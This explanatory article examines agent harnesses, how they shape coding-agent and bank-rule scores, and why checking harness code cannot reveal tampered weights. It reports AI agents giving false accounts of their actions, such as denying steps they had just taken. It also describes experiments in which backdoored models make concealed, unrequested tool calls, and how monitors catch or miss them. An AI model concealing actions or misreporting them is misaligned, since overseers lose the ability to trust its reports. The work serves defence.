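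The logs of these runs show why the harness can matter so much. Kimi K3 often wrote edit calls that lacked the required content. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action, and it stopped 48 Kimi runs for this reason. On a task to repair a payments pipeline, Kimi finished its design but then wrote the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and in a fourth harness, openJiuwen. Pi's shell, however, has no default time limit, and 34 runs got stuck in a command that never returned, so the model received no error to respond to.

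### Small differences

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, with one counted attempt per task and a 50-minute limit. In this experiment, the mini-swe-agent harness offered only a shell and stopped any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode added tools for reading, searching and editing files, and let commands run longer.

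| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six possible comparisons between harnesses showed a statistically significant difference. That difference was 1.7 points, and one significant result in six could easily be chance. Inkling's solve rate, however, was 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 10.2.

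Dan and colleagues also split the variance in whether a run succeeded by source. The task explained 32% of it, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Almost all the rest remained unexplained, even after accounting for the combination of model and harness.

The 0.3% sounds negligible, but variance shares are always small when the averages are close together and each outcome is either success or failure. If $\bar p_h$ is the average success rate in harness $h$, $\bar p$ is the overall rate and there are $H$ harnesses, the harness's share is approximately

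$$\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_h (\bar p_h - \bar p)^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

The averages for the three harnesses are 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%, and the overall rate is 93.9%. The formula gives about $0.00016/0.057$, or 0.3%, in line with the published figure. If two harnesses solved 80% and 90% of the same tasks, most developers would care about the difference, yet the harness's share would be only $0.05^2/(0.85 \times 0.15)$, or 2%. So a share of 0.3% is compatible with one of the models losing 7.5 points.

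### Cost

A harness can also change how much computation a task takes. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each pairing of model and harness tried each task once, with a 15-minute limit. For each pairing, they divided the tokens used on all 50 tasks by the number solved.

| Harness | Qwen: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
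|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points across harnesses. With 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18, so even that result is weak. Token use differed by a factor of about 40 between Goose and OpenCode.

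The factor of 40 may be too high. Qwen took about 18 turns per task in Goose, so the published figures imply roughly 750 tokens per turn, against about 26,000 in OpenCode. That leaves very little room in Goose for the instructions and history that a harness normally resends. Vats and Golev used Goose's own reported total, but for the other two harnesses they added up prompt, output and cached tokens. They consider the ratio robust, but Goose's total may omit some of the resent text. OpenCode and OpenHands, which they counted in the same way, differ by a factor of only 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax.

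The coding comparison by Dan and colleagues found differences of that smaller size. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness. Costs can differ more. In *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra cost \$4.66 per command-line task in Pi and \$19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it made more than four times as many requests to the model and solved 5 fewer tasks. Cost isn't proportional to the number of tokens, because providers usually charge less for cached text. In the same experiments, openJiuwen took 94% to 99% of its input from the cache, compared with 49% to 77% for the other harnesses.

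### Whether stronger models need less help

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, elaborate harnesses should matter less as models improve. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, comparing mini-swe-agent with OpenCode, which has more tools and a more complex workflow.

As expected, OpenCode's advantage on 300 issue-repair tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model tested, Qwen3-Max, to 2.67 points with the strongest, Qwen3.7-Max. On a public leaderboard, OpenHands' lead over mini-swe-agent also fell, from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet.

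The DeepSeek models didn't follow this pattern. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model solved 34.3% of the tasks with OpenCode and 33.7% without it. Hu and colleagues suggest a threshold effect, in which a weak model can't use a complex harness and a strong one doesn't need it. The strongest model still failed about two-thirds of the tasks, so a ceiling on the scores can't explain why it did about equally well with both harnesses.

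The trend reversed on larger tasks. On ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a whole program from scratch, only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode. On the full set of 200 programs, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. GitTaskBench, a set of 54 open-ended tasks, showed a similar pattern. But adding context compression alone to mini-swe-agent lowered both models' ProgramBench scores by about 4 to 5 points.

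Hu and colleagues report no margins of error, and the gap for Qwen narrowed from 18 extra tasks to 8 out of 300, which could be chance. Results from other benchmarks also count against a general rule. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 in all four PolyWorkBench harnesses, by 0.005 to 0.126, but its scores varied more between harnesses. The claim that better models make the harness unimportant has some support for routine bug fixes but little for other tasks.

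### Following a bank's rules

A harness can change which forbidden actions an agent takes, as well as how many tasks it completes. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) built a simulated bank with rules on matters such as refunds, identity checks and the 14-day right to withdraw from a loan. Huyut ran each of four open-weight models in five harnesses on 156 cases, for a total of 3,120 conversations. The scoring program read the actions the harness executed and counted a case as correct if the agent took no forbidden action, sent no forbidden message and did everything the rules required.

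Averaged over the models, accuracy ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. Qwen3.8 Flash Next varied much more. It ranked first of the four models, at 93.6%, when a second copy of the model reviewed each action and message, and last, at 82.1%, when the agent had to search for the rules instead of having them in its prompt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranged only from 87.8% to 89.7%, with no detectable harness effect. But the test of whether the harness effect differs between models gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for a difference is only suggestive.

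The reviewer cut the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agents refuse more permitted requests. It didn't help with the deadline for withdrawing from a loan, where agents were right in 67% of cases with or without it. The reviewer had the same weights as the agent, and Huyut thinks it probably made the same mistakes counting days.

In about a quarter of the violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. This was most common in a harness where the model returns a list of actions and a message in a single JSON reply. In several cases the model listed a withdrawal, then corrected its date calculation while writing the message and told the customer that the deadline had passed. The harness still executed the list, although someone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

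Huyut says his results agree with Gringras's study of six models. In that study, the harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in safety scores overall, but its effect differed greatly from model to model. Gringras used question-answering benchmarks, while Huyut scored executed actions.

### Why the studies disagree

Easy tasks hide differences between harnesses. In Huyut's first pilot, every harness got at least 97.3% of cases right, so he made the cases harder before the main experiment. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also scored near the ceiling on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Grading affects the results too, because many PolyWorkBench commerce tasks give a score close to zero after a single error in arithmetic or format. A small change in an agent's behaviour can therefore lose most of a task's marks.

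Whether the harness appears to matter more than the model depends on which models are compared. Two of the three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2 were nearly equal, and most of the difference between models came from Inkling. If the earlier variance formula is applied to the models instead of the harnesses, leaving out Inkling reduces the model's share from about 2.6% to less than 0.1%, while adding a very weak model would raise it. These percentages therefore apply only to the models and harnesses tested.

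Which model and harness work best together also depends on the tools and the time limit. A model that writes malformed edit calls may do better with a harness that helps it recover, or with one that offers only a shell. A slow harness lowers scores more under a 15-minute limit than under the eight hours that *Finding the Right Fit* allowed for its command-line tasks. Dan and colleagues reran attempts that had reached the time limit without passing, which probably reduced the penalty for slow pairings.

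Training may explain some of the rest. The Polar experiments showed that reinforcement learning through a particular harness can raise a model's score in that harness, and a vendor may train its models in its own product. Claude Opus 4.8's high score in Claude Code fits this. But in *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on only two of the three sets of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex. These studies used finished models, so they can't separate the effect of training from other differences between harnesses.

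Vats and Golev want leaderboards to rank pairs of model and harness, and to publish the harness's full specification, token use and delay with every score. Huyut gives banks similar advice about what to test before deployment. Reports should also include the time limit and the number of runs, because these can change a result substantially. A developer who moves a model to a new harness can't assume that its old score, or its old record of following rules, still applies.

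### What the scores reveal about the weights

These experiments show that the same weights can act quite differently in different harnesses. They don't test whether the weights are sound. Suppose altered weights $\theta'$ behave exactly like the original $\theta$ except when a trigger is present, and the trigger appears in a fraction $q$ of the benchmark's tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1, then in any harness $h$ the expected scores satisfy

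$$|S(\theta,h) - S(\theta',h)| \le q.$$

If none of the tasks contains the trigger, $q = 0$, and the two sets of weights have the same expected score. Testing in four harnesses instead of one doesn't change this unless one of them supplies the trigger.

The score may not change even when the trigger is present, because PolyWorkBench's scripts grade the files an agent leaves behind. An agent that completed the spreadsheet and also sent a copy to a stranger could still get full marks. A poor score in one harness is not a sign of tampering either. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 0.923 to 0.698 when the same model ran in Codex instead of Claude Code.

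## Why checking harness code cannot reveal a tampered model

Unlike benchmarks, many routine software checks don't run the model. A reviewer may read the harness's source code, or a script may compare a harness file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) with an expected value. Neither check can reveal tampered weights, because its result doesn't depend on them.

### The argument in symbols

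Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, write a model as a function $y = LM_m(c)$ from a context $c$ to an output $y$. Sampling makes the output random, so Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use a probability distribution instead and define a harness $h$ as a set of procedures around it. With $\theta$ for the weights, one step of a run is

$$c_t = C_h(s_t), \qquad a_t \text{ drawn from } \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \text{ drawn from } U_h(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

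The state $s_t$ holds the task, the conversation so far, the files and the remaining budget. $C_h$ builds the prompt from this state. The model writes the output $a_t$, and $U_h$ parses it, runs any tool call and produces the result $o_t$ and the next state. Another procedure decides when to stop. If the serving engine and its settings stay the same, $\theta$ appears only in the middle expression.

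Let $K(h, r)$ be a check of the harness alone, whose result depends only on the harness $h$ and some test inputs $r$. Replacing the weights $\theta$ with tampered weights $\theta'$ changes neither $h$ nor $r$, so the result stays the same. Since the check passes equally often with sound and tampered weights, it gives no reason to change one's estimate of the risk of tampering. An operator who thought there was a 1% chance of tampering before a flawless code review should still think it is 1% afterwards.

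One exception is when the same company delivered both the harness and the weights. An unexplained change in the harness is then a reason to distrust the company, and therefore its weights. Training can also link the model to the harness. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) argues that a model trained to optimality in a harness carries the preferences among actions that the harness induced, although it contains none of the harness's code. But someone can alter the weights after that training without changing the harness.

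If two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, write the same output $a$ in the same state $s$, the result and the next state follow the same distribution, $U_h(\cdot \mid s, a)$. The outcomes may still differ, since a network connection can fail in only one of the runs, but the weights don't cause that difference.

Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a complete run $\tau$. Dividing the probability under the altered weights by the probability under the original ones cancels every harness term:

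$$\frac{P_{\theta'}(\tau)}{P_\theta(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)}.$$

Any evidence in a run about which weights produced it must therefore be in the prompts and the model's outputs. Suppose the original weights produce a certain call once in a million times in some context, and the altered weights produce it nine times in ten. Seeing that call multiplies the odds of tampering by 900,000. But an operator can rarely do this calculation, because it requires both sets of weights.

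This argument assumes that the harness is a fixed program, but some harnesses leave part of their work to the model. Wang and colleagues include summaries of old turns in $U_h$, and in their experiments the same model writes them. The argument still holds if each summary counts as a separate step with its own model output. Pan and colleagues move much of a harness's policy from code into a document that a model interprets, though they keep tool execution, parsing, sandboxes and logging in ordinary code. For one coding harness, the move replaced 60,100 tokens of code with 2,900 tokens of English. The English is much easier to review, but a rule in it, such as not finishing without evidence from the target file, works only if the model follows it.

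### Tests without a model

Running the harness doesn't necessarily test the model either. *Unit testing*, part of the manual for Pydantic's agent framework, recommends replacing the model with a stand-in called `TestModel`, which by default calls every available tool and then returns a reply. In the manual's weather example, the prompt asks about London on 28 November 2024, but the stand-in uses hardcoded values and requests the weather for location `a` on 1 January 2024. A separate setting blocks accidental requests to a real model.

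These tests run quickly and give the same result every time, so they suit checking the code that handles a call. Pydantic warns that they don't check whether the model's answers are good. They can also miss parts of the harness. `TestModel` always supplies a date in the past, so the example's code for future forecasts goes untested until the developer writes another stand-in that supplies a future date.

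OpenAI tests Codex in a similar way. In a test that OpenAI (2025) added to the Codex repository, a mock server returns a prepared reply that requests the command `git init`, which isn't on the list of trusted commands. The test confirms that Codex asks for approval, runs the command once approval arrives, and returns a second prepared reply, "Enjoy your new git repo!" A later change, *Add Python SDK app-server integration harness* (aibrahim-oai, 2026), starts the real Codex server process and replaces only the connection to the model. This makes the test more realistic, but it still doesn't run any model weights.

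Testing a harness can expose a serious fault, such as an approval step that doesn't work. According to OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness*, all the agent logic is in one part of the codebase, Codex core, so a reviewer also knows where to look. But the reviewer could read every line of that code without learning which model weights will generate the next tool call.

### One request, two sets of weights

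Suppose a folder contains `notes.txt` and `salary.txt`, and the agent has one tool, `read_file`, which takes a path as a string. The user's account can read both files, and no harness rule restricts the tool. The user asks for a summary of `notes.txt`.

With the original weights $\theta$, the model writes one call:

```json
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "notes.txt"}}
```

With the altered weights $\theta'$, it writes the same call and then another:

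```json
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "salary.txt"}}
```

Both paths are strings, so both calls fit the schema. The harness runs each call and adds the file's contents to the next prompt. The model then summarizes the notes, and its summary could be identical in both runs.

| Item | Same in both runs? | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code, parser and chat template, with their hashes | Yes | None |
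| Tool schema and permission settings | Yes | None |
| Weights file | No | Contents and hash; the name and size can match |
| Contents of the two text files | Yes | None, though the system may record a new access time for `salary.txt` |
| First prompt | Yes | None |
| Complete log of tool calls | No | An extra entry for `salary.txt` |
| Second prompt | No | Also includes the contents of `salary.txt` |
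| Tokens used | No | More with the altered weights |
| Summary shown to the user | Possibly | Perhaps none |

A tampered weights file has a different hash from the original, but the operator needs a trusted hash to compare it with, such as one the developer has signed. With a hosted model, the customer has no weights file to hash.

The second prompt also matters more when the model runs on a provider's servers, because the harness sends the contents of `salary.txt` there as part of its normal work, without a further tool call. If the model runs on the user's own machine, the contents stay there unless a later call sends them elsewhere.

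The extra log entry is a reason to investigate that checking the harness files would not have provided, but it doesn't prove tampering. An untampered model might open `salary.txt` because the notes refer to it, or because it misread the request. Sampling can also produce different calls from the same weights.

### Interpreters, compilers and deputies

A harness is like an interpreter, a program that runs scripts other people wrote. The Python interpreter has the same hash whether its next script prints a greeting or empties a folder. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agents that express their work as code, notes that running model output leaves traces a harness can store and act on. For `salary.txt`, running the call shows that the file was opened but not why, so the survey goes too far in claiming that execution lets the harness verify what the model intended.

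An interpreter normally runs a script that already exists, so a cautious user can read it first. A harness runs calls that the model writes during the run, often in response to the previous result, so there is no complete script to read beforehand. Reading the weights is no substitute, because they are billions of numbers with no line such as `open salary.txt`.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an older case in which reviewers examine the wrong thing. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how he altered a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. When the altered compiler translated the Unix login program, it made the program accept a second password known to Thompson. Another alteration made the compiler reinsert both changes whenever someone recompiled it from its own source. Thompson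 could then restore the compiler's clean source code. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, even though both running programs would be altered.

In both Thompson's attack and an attack on a model's weights, the source code under review is sound and the harmful behaviour comes from elsewhere. But Thompson's attack changed the executable login program, so its hash would differ from that of one built with a clean compiler. Tampered weights leave both the harness's source code and its executable unchanged. Unlike Thompson's alteration, they also don't reinsert themselves when someone rebuilds the software.

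Compilers have a defence that is hard to apply to models. A note in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture mentions a countermeasure from a later PhD dissertation, which is to rebuild the suspect compiler from source using a second compiler and compare the result with the suspect version. This works because the source and a repeatable build process determine the executable. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to repeat its whole training with the same data, code and random choices, which few operators could afford even if the developer published everything they needed.

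Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) concerns whose permissions bad behaviour uses, whereas Thompson's case concerns where it can hide. Hardy describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which the user had no permission to change. Because the file was in the compiler's directory, the compiler was able to overwrite it, and did.

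Hardy points out that the code for writing the debugging output was correct when written, and became dangerous when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, `read_file` correctly opens the path the model supplies, and the user's account gives it permission to open `salary.txt`.

Hardy's compiler held permissions from two sources, its own and the user's, and couldn't specify which a request should use. The harness in the notes example, by contrast, has only the user's permissions, and the model has none of its own. Keeping two sets of permissions apart wouldn't block the second call, because the user is allowed to read `salary.txt`.

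Hardy's remedy, still useful today, was capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise access to it. When the user asks about `notes.txt`, the application could give the tool a capability for that file alone, and a request for `salary.txt` would fail whether or not the model had been tampered with. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents. They work well when the user's request names the files. If a user asks an agent why a program is slow, nobody knows in advance which files the agent will need, so someone has to grant broader access.

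### Why ordinary testing can miss a rare condition

Testing the complete agent with its real weights avoids the first problem, because the result then depends on $\theta$. But the tests may never trigger the backdoor.

If a random test meets the condition with probability $p$, it misses with probability $1-p$. The chance that $n$ independent tests meet it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For a condition that occurs once in a million inputs, 10,000 tests give a chance of about 1%. Setting the expression equal to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives

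$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

so a 95% chance takes about three million tests.

| How often the condition occurs | Chance that 10,000 tests meet it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | About 3 billion |

If 10,000 tests never meet the condition, they show with 95% confidence only that it is rarer than about 1 in 3,300. They give almost no information about how much rarer it is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that sampling can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, because the observed frequency will almost always be zero in both cases.

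A rare condition can still come up often in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its evaluation contained. A service with a million requests a day would meet a one-in-a-million condition about once a day on average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise predicts that public use will bring out behaviour that is almost impossible to observe during testing.

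Wang and colleagues ran each of their models on 107 medical tasks, in five harnesses with three random seeds each, for a total of 1,605 runs per model. If those runs were independent draws, they would have a 0.16% chance of meeting the one-in-a-million condition at least once. If the condition depends only on the wording of the task, repeating a task doesn't raise the chance, which stays at about 0.01%.

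The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the inputs the agent will get in use. An attacker has no reason to choose a condition that appears in public benchmarks. A phrase could be absent from every test but appear in half of one company's documents, so $p$ would be zero for the tests and 0.5 for that company.

Finally, a test can meet the condition and still fail to detect what follows. Let $d$ be the probability that a test raises an alarm once the condition is present. The chance of at least one alarm in $n$ tests is $1-(1-pd)^n$. If $d$ is one half, six million tests are needed instead of three million. In the notes example, a test that grades only the summary may have $d = 0$, in which case running more tests won't help. Checking which files the agent opened takes little effort and raises $d$ far more than running the same test again.

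Methods more sophisticated than random testing also have theoretical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that if secure digital signatures exist, someone can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test of its outputs can find. They also proved that if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, someone can hide a backdoor in certain simple classifiers even from a person who inspects all the weights.

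Those proofs concern classifiers and particular constructions, so they don't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, a defender can recover the condition that triggers it. The defender must know the training procedure and have as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Because the model learned the condition from labelled examples, the defender can learn it by repeating the training. Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with this result.

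But the defender's examples must include inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an operator with no reason to suspect a backdoor is unlikely to have such inputs. Kaneko also distinguishes recovering the condition from detecting that a backdoor exists, and his proof covers only recovery.

### What the harness can still record and refuse

A harness can execute a tampered model's call without hiding it. The harness must receive the call for `salary.txt` before running it, so a complete log includes the call. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes a record of each turn that lists command runs, file changes and other tool calls as separate items. Wang and colleagues recorded every request and response through a proxy between the harness and the model, so their record didn't depend on each harness's own logging.

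Such a log helps only if it contains the actual arguments and someone compares them with the request. The entry `read_file: success` would be the same for either file. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies hidden tool calls from tampered open-weight models, also bases its defences on inspecting the calls. Measuring how often inspection catches a bad call requires experiments.

A harness can also refuse the call, and then it helps the operator that $U_h$ doesn't contain $\theta$. A rule that blocks `read_file` from opening `salary.txt` blocks it for the altered weights just as it does for the original ones. Let $A_h(s)$ be the set of calls that the harness will execute in state $s$. If the rules work as written, every executed call belongs to $A_h(s)$, whatever weights are loaded. A code review can help establish what is in that set, so it can show that no model could read `salary.txt` through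 this tool, but it can't show whether the current model would try.

That guarantee weakens as the set $A_h(s)$ grows. If the agent also has an unrestricted shell, the set includes commands that print `salary.txt`, and the rule on `read_file` achieves little. Even if `notes.txt` were the only file the agent could read, altered weights could still produce a false summary of it. The summary is an ordinary reply to the user, so there is no tool call for the harness to block.

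## Experiments that change the model and keep the harness

Because reading harness code can't show whether a model is sound, some experiments keep the harness fixed and change the weights. In September 2026, researchers at the company Armada published *SilentCall*, which describes one such experiment on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For each size, they compared Qwen's released base model, a version they had fine-tuned on clean conversations, and versions they had tampered with. The clean version matters because fine-tuning changes a model's calls even when nobody intends harm. Every version ran in vLLM with the Hermes parser, so the same code turned each version's text into tool calls.

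The researchers gave the models the same 1,000 requests with and without the backdoor's condition. When the condition was present, the tampered models added an unrequested, harmful call at least 99.6% of the time and never mentioned it in their replies. They made that call on at most 0.6% of requests without the condition. The base and clean versions never made it.

The tampered models also handled ordinary requests well. They made the right tool call 88% to 90% of the time, compared with about 88% for the clean versions and 57% to 60% for the base models Qwen released. An operator choosing on performance alone would have preferred a tampered model to a base model.

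Standard benchmarks didn't separate the tampered models from the clean ones either. The researchers ran 18 of them, covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. On one tool-use benchmark the tampered 8B models scored 6 to 8 points below the base model, but the clean version fell by a similar amount.

### An agent's reply is no record of its actions

The tampering is why the replies didn't mention the harmful call. When the researchers put the same call and its result into the base model's history, more than 90% of its replies mentioned the call.

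Untampered agents also leave most of their actions out of their reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared each final message with the harness's log of tool calls and found that the messages mentioned about one logged action in eleven. A language model given only the final message could recover roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the type of each action, such as reading or writing a file.

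Most of these omissions are probably harmless, since few people who ask for a bug fix want a list of every file the agent opened. But if a typical report leaves out ten of every eleven actions, a user can't conclude from an action's absence in the report that the agent didn't take it.

The study is less informative about false claims. When simple matching rules couldn't place a claim, a language model judged whether the log supported it. In a hand-checked sample of 99 such claims, the model accepted 66, and the researchers agreed with only 29 of those. They therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents make false claims. If the model also matched claims with the wrong actions too readily, the true share of reported actions could be even lower than one in eleven.

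Other evidence shows that agents sometimes give false reports. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of problems with agents, and 679 of them (10.3%) described an agent misstating what it had done. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. People mostly write such posts when something has gone wrong, so 10.3% is not the share of agent runs with a false report. The agents in Huyut's simulated bank also sometimes denied actions they had just taken.

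Asking the model to be careful doesn't reliably prevent false reports. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a general reminder to check the report against the executed actions increased false statements. A better design shows the user the harness's own list of calls next to the model's summary.

### Inspecting each call before it runs

The Armada researchers' main defence is a tool-call monitor, which inspects each tool call before it runs. It has two stages because some calls look dangerous by themselves, while others are dangerous only if the user didn't ask for them.

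A small classifier with 66 million parameters reads the tool's name and arguments and labels the call safe, warning or critical. In the recommended set-up, safe and warning calls run immediately. Critical calls go to a judge, a general-purpose language model that also reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. If the monitor can't parse the judge's answer, it blocks the call.

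The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 recorded shell calls, of which 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 harmful.

| Set-up | Harmful calls caught | False alarms | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical calls | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical and warning calls | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| GPT-5 nano judges critical calls | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
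| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical calls | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The recommended version uses Qwen3.5-2B as a judge on critical calls. It caught every harmful call and wrongly blocked about 118 legitimate ones. The classifier alone wrongly flagged 1,116, including harmless diagnostic commands and administrative work such as installing a scheduled job. Raising its threshold couldn't eliminate these false alarms without missing every harmful call, because one legitimate call scored higher than all the harmful ones. Whether a scheduled job is suspicious depends on what the user asked for, and only the judge has access to the user's request.

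A bad judge can make the monitor worse. The smallest judge approved two harmful calls that the classifier had correctly flagged. The judge's explanations are also unreliable as evidence. Qwen3.5-2B once correctly blocked a harmful call but cited a network destination that appeared in its instructions and not in the call. Sampling settings matter too. In an earlier run with random sampling, detection was lower, at 73%, and false alarms were higher, at 29%.

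The 100% figure measures how consistently the monitor recognised one command, because all 3,181 harmful calls were that same command placed in different conversations. The researchers therefore give no confidence interval. The command wasn't in the classifier's training set, so the result is some evidence that the classifier can recognise new commands, but one example isn't enough to estimate how many. The false-alarm rate is better supported because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands.

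Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden for an agent that makes many calls. If errors were independent, a run of 100 legitimate calls would have a probability of

$$1-(1-0.0173)^{100} \approx 0.83$$

of at least one false alarm. Almost all alarms would also be false if harmful calls are rare. Let $r$ be the share of calls that are harmful, $d$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The probability that a flagged call is really harmful is

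$$\frac{rd}{rd+(1-r)f}.$$

With $d=1$, $f=0.0173$ and one harmful call in 100,000, this is about 0.06%, or one real alarm for every 1,730 false ones. If an operator sent every alarm to a person, that person would soon tire of them, as people do with ordinary approval prompts. Letting the model try again without the blocked call would reduce this fatigue, but it could stop legitimate work.

The delay should be shorter in normal use than in the test. Almost a third of the test calls were harmful, so 43% of all calls went to the judge. If nearly every call were legitimate, about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay would fall from 520 to roughly 200 milliseconds.

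### Three checks on the model itself

The other three checks in *SilentCall* examine a model before anyone deploys it.

#### Sampling at high temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature $T$, the probability of token $v$ becomes

$$p_T(v)=\frac{p_\theta(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_w p_\theta(w)^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9999 and 0.0001. At $T=2$ the formula takes the square root of each and rescales, so the rare token's probability rises about a hundredfold, to 0.01. Calls that a model almost never makes can therefore appear often enough to notice, even if the tester doesn't know what normally triggers them.

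The researchers gave each model 1,000 ordinary requests, repeated with different random seeds. At temperature 2, the tampered models made the harmful call on 2% to 4% of requests. The clean versions never made it in 12,000 attempts at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. A rule that flagged any model making the call in more than 0.5% of 3,000 attempts caught all six tampered versions and flagged neither clean one.

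This check requires the weights, a way to run them and a way to recognise the harmful call. The last is a serious limitation, because the researchers searched for a command they already knew. They suggest using the monitor's classifier instead but didn't test this. Since the classifier alone flags about 16% of legitimate calls, a real signal of 2% to 4% could be hard to see. One odd call that recurred across unrelated requests would be easier to spot.

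#### Comparing weights with a clean counterpart

The researchers tested whether the tampered model had changed more than a clean model trained in the same way. Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so a difference from the base model does not prove tampering.

For each table of weights, they computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two collections of numbers are. If $F(x)$ is the share of a table's numbers that are no larger than $x$, the statistic is

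$$D=\max_x |F_{\text{suspect}}(x)-F_{\text{base}}(x)|.$$

The model's score was the largest $D$ over all the tables. For the 4B model, it was 0.0067 with tampering and 0.0030 without, a ratio of 2.2. For the 8B model, it was 0.0410 with tampering and 0.0280 without, a ratio of 1.5.

Some of this gap came from longer training. When the researchers compared models after almost the same number of training steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25. The second is below 1.3, the threshold they propose for flagging a model. They trained only one clean model of each size, so they couldn't measure how much the score varies between clean models. Another version of this check, which compares the models' internal activity, separated the 8B models but barely separated the 4B ones.

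The check requires the base weights and enough knowledge of the suspect model's training to produce a clean counterpart. A model hub, a site that distributes models, might be able to do this for selected uploads, but an ordinary operator probably couldn't.

#### Alignment benchmarks

The last check, which requires a clean counterpart, looked for damage on four benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and appropriate refusal. It failed to detect the tampering. On TruthfulQA, the tampered 8B model scored 55.6 and the clean one 55.3, while the base model scored 67.0, so the drop came from fine-tuning in general. On XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals, the tampered models did better than the clean ones. The only large gap was 7.7 points on a bias benchmark. It appeared only for the 8B model, and with one clean model for comparison, it could be chance. These benchmarks average over ordinary questions,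 which don't contain the condition.

| Check | Access needed | Who can realistically run it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call monitor | The agent's calls, and the conversation for the judge | Anyone who runs the agent | Caught every instance of one harmful call, with 1.73% false alarms |
| High-temperature sampling | The weights and a way to recognise the call | Anyone with the weights | Flagged all six tampered models and neither clean one |
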